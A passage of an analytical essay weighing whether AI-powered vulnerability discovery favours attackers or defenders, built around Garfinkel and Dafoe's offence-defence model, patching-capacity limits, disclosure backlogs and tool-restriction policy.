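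Deciding which technologies are defensive is difficult. A model that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and attackers can learn where a flaw was even from a published repair. The principle is therefore easier to apply to funding repairs than to releasing a port scanner.

Defenders may also benefit more from the same tool than attackers do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers. Defenders can observe and rearrange their own networks, for example by moving a vulnerable machine behind another layer of protection. A software company usually has its complete source code, while an outsider may have only the finished program. The company also has the authority to change the code.

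Defenders' authority to change their own code can make a large difference. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that companies using Anthropic's Claude Security patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the speed to the companies fixing their own code, which they could do without coordinating with anyone else. There is no comparable figure for attackers, but an attacker who found the same flaws could only exploit them or keep them secret.

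But few organisations have all these advantages. A hospital may know its network well but be unable to rewrite the software in its infusion pumps, while the pumps' manufacturer can rewrite the software but doesn't see the network. With open-source software, attackers can read the same code as the maintainers. Lohn also lists substantial advantages for attackers. They need only one success, they choose whom to attack and when, and they can tolerate failures that a hospital's systems cannot.

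### How more investment could favour attackers, then defenders

If attackers and defenders both get better tools, which side benefits may depend on how good the tools become. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied this problem for wars and cyberattacks. The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars have mostly treated it as a fixed feature of a period's technology, but Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it can change as both sides invest more, even if neither outspends the other.

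Their cyber model counts *zero-days*, here meaning flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random. Defenders miss any given flaw with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the expected number of zero-days is *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*. The table applies this to a system with ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

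| Flaws found by each side | Chance that defenders missed a given flaw | Attackers' expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Attackers gain at first because two small random samples rarely overlap, so most of what the attackers find is new to the defenders. After the halfway point, the defenders' wider coverage matters more. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern in ground wars, where an invader can concentrate on a weak point until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front. They don't expect it in missile defence, where more missiles on both sides probably help the attacker throughout, because some interceptors miss and a defender is unlikely ever to cover every possible path.

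The cyber model depends on four simplifying assumptions:

- What attackers find has no connection with what defenders find.
- Nobody introduces new flaws while the two sides are searching.
- Each side's discoveries rise in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left.
- A flaw is of no use to attackers once defenders have found it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe tested several changes to the model. The pattern held when extra effort brought smaller returns, and defenders did better when the two sides tended to find the same flaws. By definition, a flaw that defenders know about is no longer a zero-day, so the model assumes attackers can't use it. But an attacker can still use it until somebody fixes it.

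### Whether patching capacity breaks the argument

AI has greatly sped up the discovery of flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Since nobody knows how many flaws remain, this count doesn't show whether defenders have passed the point where further investment helps them. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, saw signs in November that the surge of AI-prompted patches to it had peaked. The easier flaws may be running out, or people may be sending fewer patches.

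There is some evidence that people using AI find the same flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools. If attackers use similar tools, they will often find flaws that defenders already know about. This favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but in practice only if defenders fix those flaws first.

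The supply of flaws can also grow. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders would have to find flaws faster than developers create new ones. AI could speed up both, so it is unclear whether defenders would gain.

The model also treats everyone with an interest in fixing software as a single defender. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many organisations invest very little in security, run old software and have relied on attackers not finding them worth the effort. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. As AI makes each attack cheaper, more of these businesses become worth attacking.

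Attackers using AI agents can do a lot of damage in two weeks. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut software. The agents broke into the first system in under four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready may not help for long. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can work out exploits from the public clues that open-source projects leave while preparing a fix.

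The clearest sign of a shortage of patching capacity is the backlog of flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, the dashboard's totals were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these may not be real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check. On the other hand, a patch protects only the users who install it, and the dashboard does not count installations.

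A small change to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why this matters. Suppose the system still has ten flaws, but defenders can fix only three, however many they find. Attackers can use any unfixed flaw they find.

| Flaws found by each side | Attackers' usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Attackers' usable flaws if defenders can fix only three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
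| 8 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 |

With the limit on repairs, better discovery tools help attackers throughout. The later stage that favours defenders never occurs, even though defenders eventually know about every flaw.

Cosandal and colleagues reach a related result by modelling each flaw from its creation to its repair. In the model, attackers who use a flaw attract others, so their number can grow while defenders look for the flaw and then work through a queue of repairs. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the defenders' spare patching capacity. Spare patching capacity is the rate at which defenders can patch flaws minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

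Spare patching capacity can disappear quickly. If a team can patch ten flaws a week and eight new ones appear, it has spare capacity for two more. If AI-written code raises the number of new flaws to nine and a half, that spare capacity falls by three-quarters, although the team's workload has risen by less than a fifth. Cosandal and colleagues also find that defenders who must divide a fixed total between discovery and patching do best when their discovery rate equals their spare patching capacity. In this example, most of the total would go to patching.

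In one of their numerical examples, AI improves attack and defence by the same factor, but defenders still end up worse off because they don't find flaws fast enough to keep up with the growth in attackers. The example is a warning rather than a forecast, because it comes from a version of the model in which attackers can keep attracting others without limit. In another version, interest in a flaw fades over time, and the average number of exploits stays finite.

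Patching capacity can also grow. *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that one part of the Linux kernel had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But Stenberg finds that assessing a report takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the problem.

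Better filtering would therefore help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. People also need to check the patches. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet discusses a study he co-wrote on how often AI-written patches succeed. Installing patches too quickly is also risky. Hendrix and Faler list outages in a single week at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration that rushed patching may have caused.

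Limited patching capacity does not refute Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, but it means defenders benefit only once they can check vulnerabilities, fix them and install the fixes almost as fast as new ones are found. A large company that controls its own software could do this long before a water utility that depends on several suppliers, so the same tool could favour defenders in one organisation and attackers in another.

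This fits Lohn's conclusion that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards, not only on the technology.

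### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute comes from mixing the three senses of "neutral": design, policy and effect.

| Argument | Mainly about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose lies with the user | Design | Whether a supplier can check the user instead |
| An open standard cannot exclude anyone | Policy | Whether companies that run servers can choose their users |
| Judging purpose gives someone power over research | Policy | Whether the restriction would work |
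| Copies survive removal | Effect | Whether a supplier can restrict hosted services or later versions |
| Designs can favour some groups | Design | Whether a particular design favours defenders |
| Defensive technology should come first | Policy | Which technologies are defensive |
| Defenders know, own and can change their systems | Effect | Whether they have the staff and money to do it |
| More investment eventually favours defenders | Effect | Whether they can repair what they find |

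Several of these arguments are compatible. A person can accept that a port scanner works the same way for everyone and that deleting one from a marketplace would achieve nothing, and still want a model company to verify who uses its strongest cyber model.

Some arguments against restriction depend on it affecting attackers and defenders unequally. Tenable complained that GitHub's removal of the ProxyLogon exploit hurt defenders more than attackers. If that was true, the removal was not neutral in effect, and a restriction that hurts attackers more is at least conceivable. Better data could in principle have settled which group lost more.

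If defenders get more from the same tool, the tool is not neutral in effect, but that is a reason for a neutral policy, because giving everyone the tool would help defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model could support giving defenders a head start as long as better flaw discovery mostly helps attackers, but the case for open release is stronger once defenders can find and fix most flaws.

The factual disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon attackers will get an equivalent tool and whether defenders can make enough repairs before then. Model companies could help resolve it by publishing how many flaws their approved users fix, and threat researchers could help by tracking what attackers use after losing access to a tool.

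Data would not settle who should make these decisions. Supporters and opponents of restriction disagree about how much it matters when a model company turns away an independent researcher in the hope of making other people safer, or when an organisation is attacked with a framework that is free so that people can use it without asking permission. They could still agree that anyone who refuses access should give reasons and hear appeals, since people find it hard to trust even a well-aimed restriction when refusals are unexplained.
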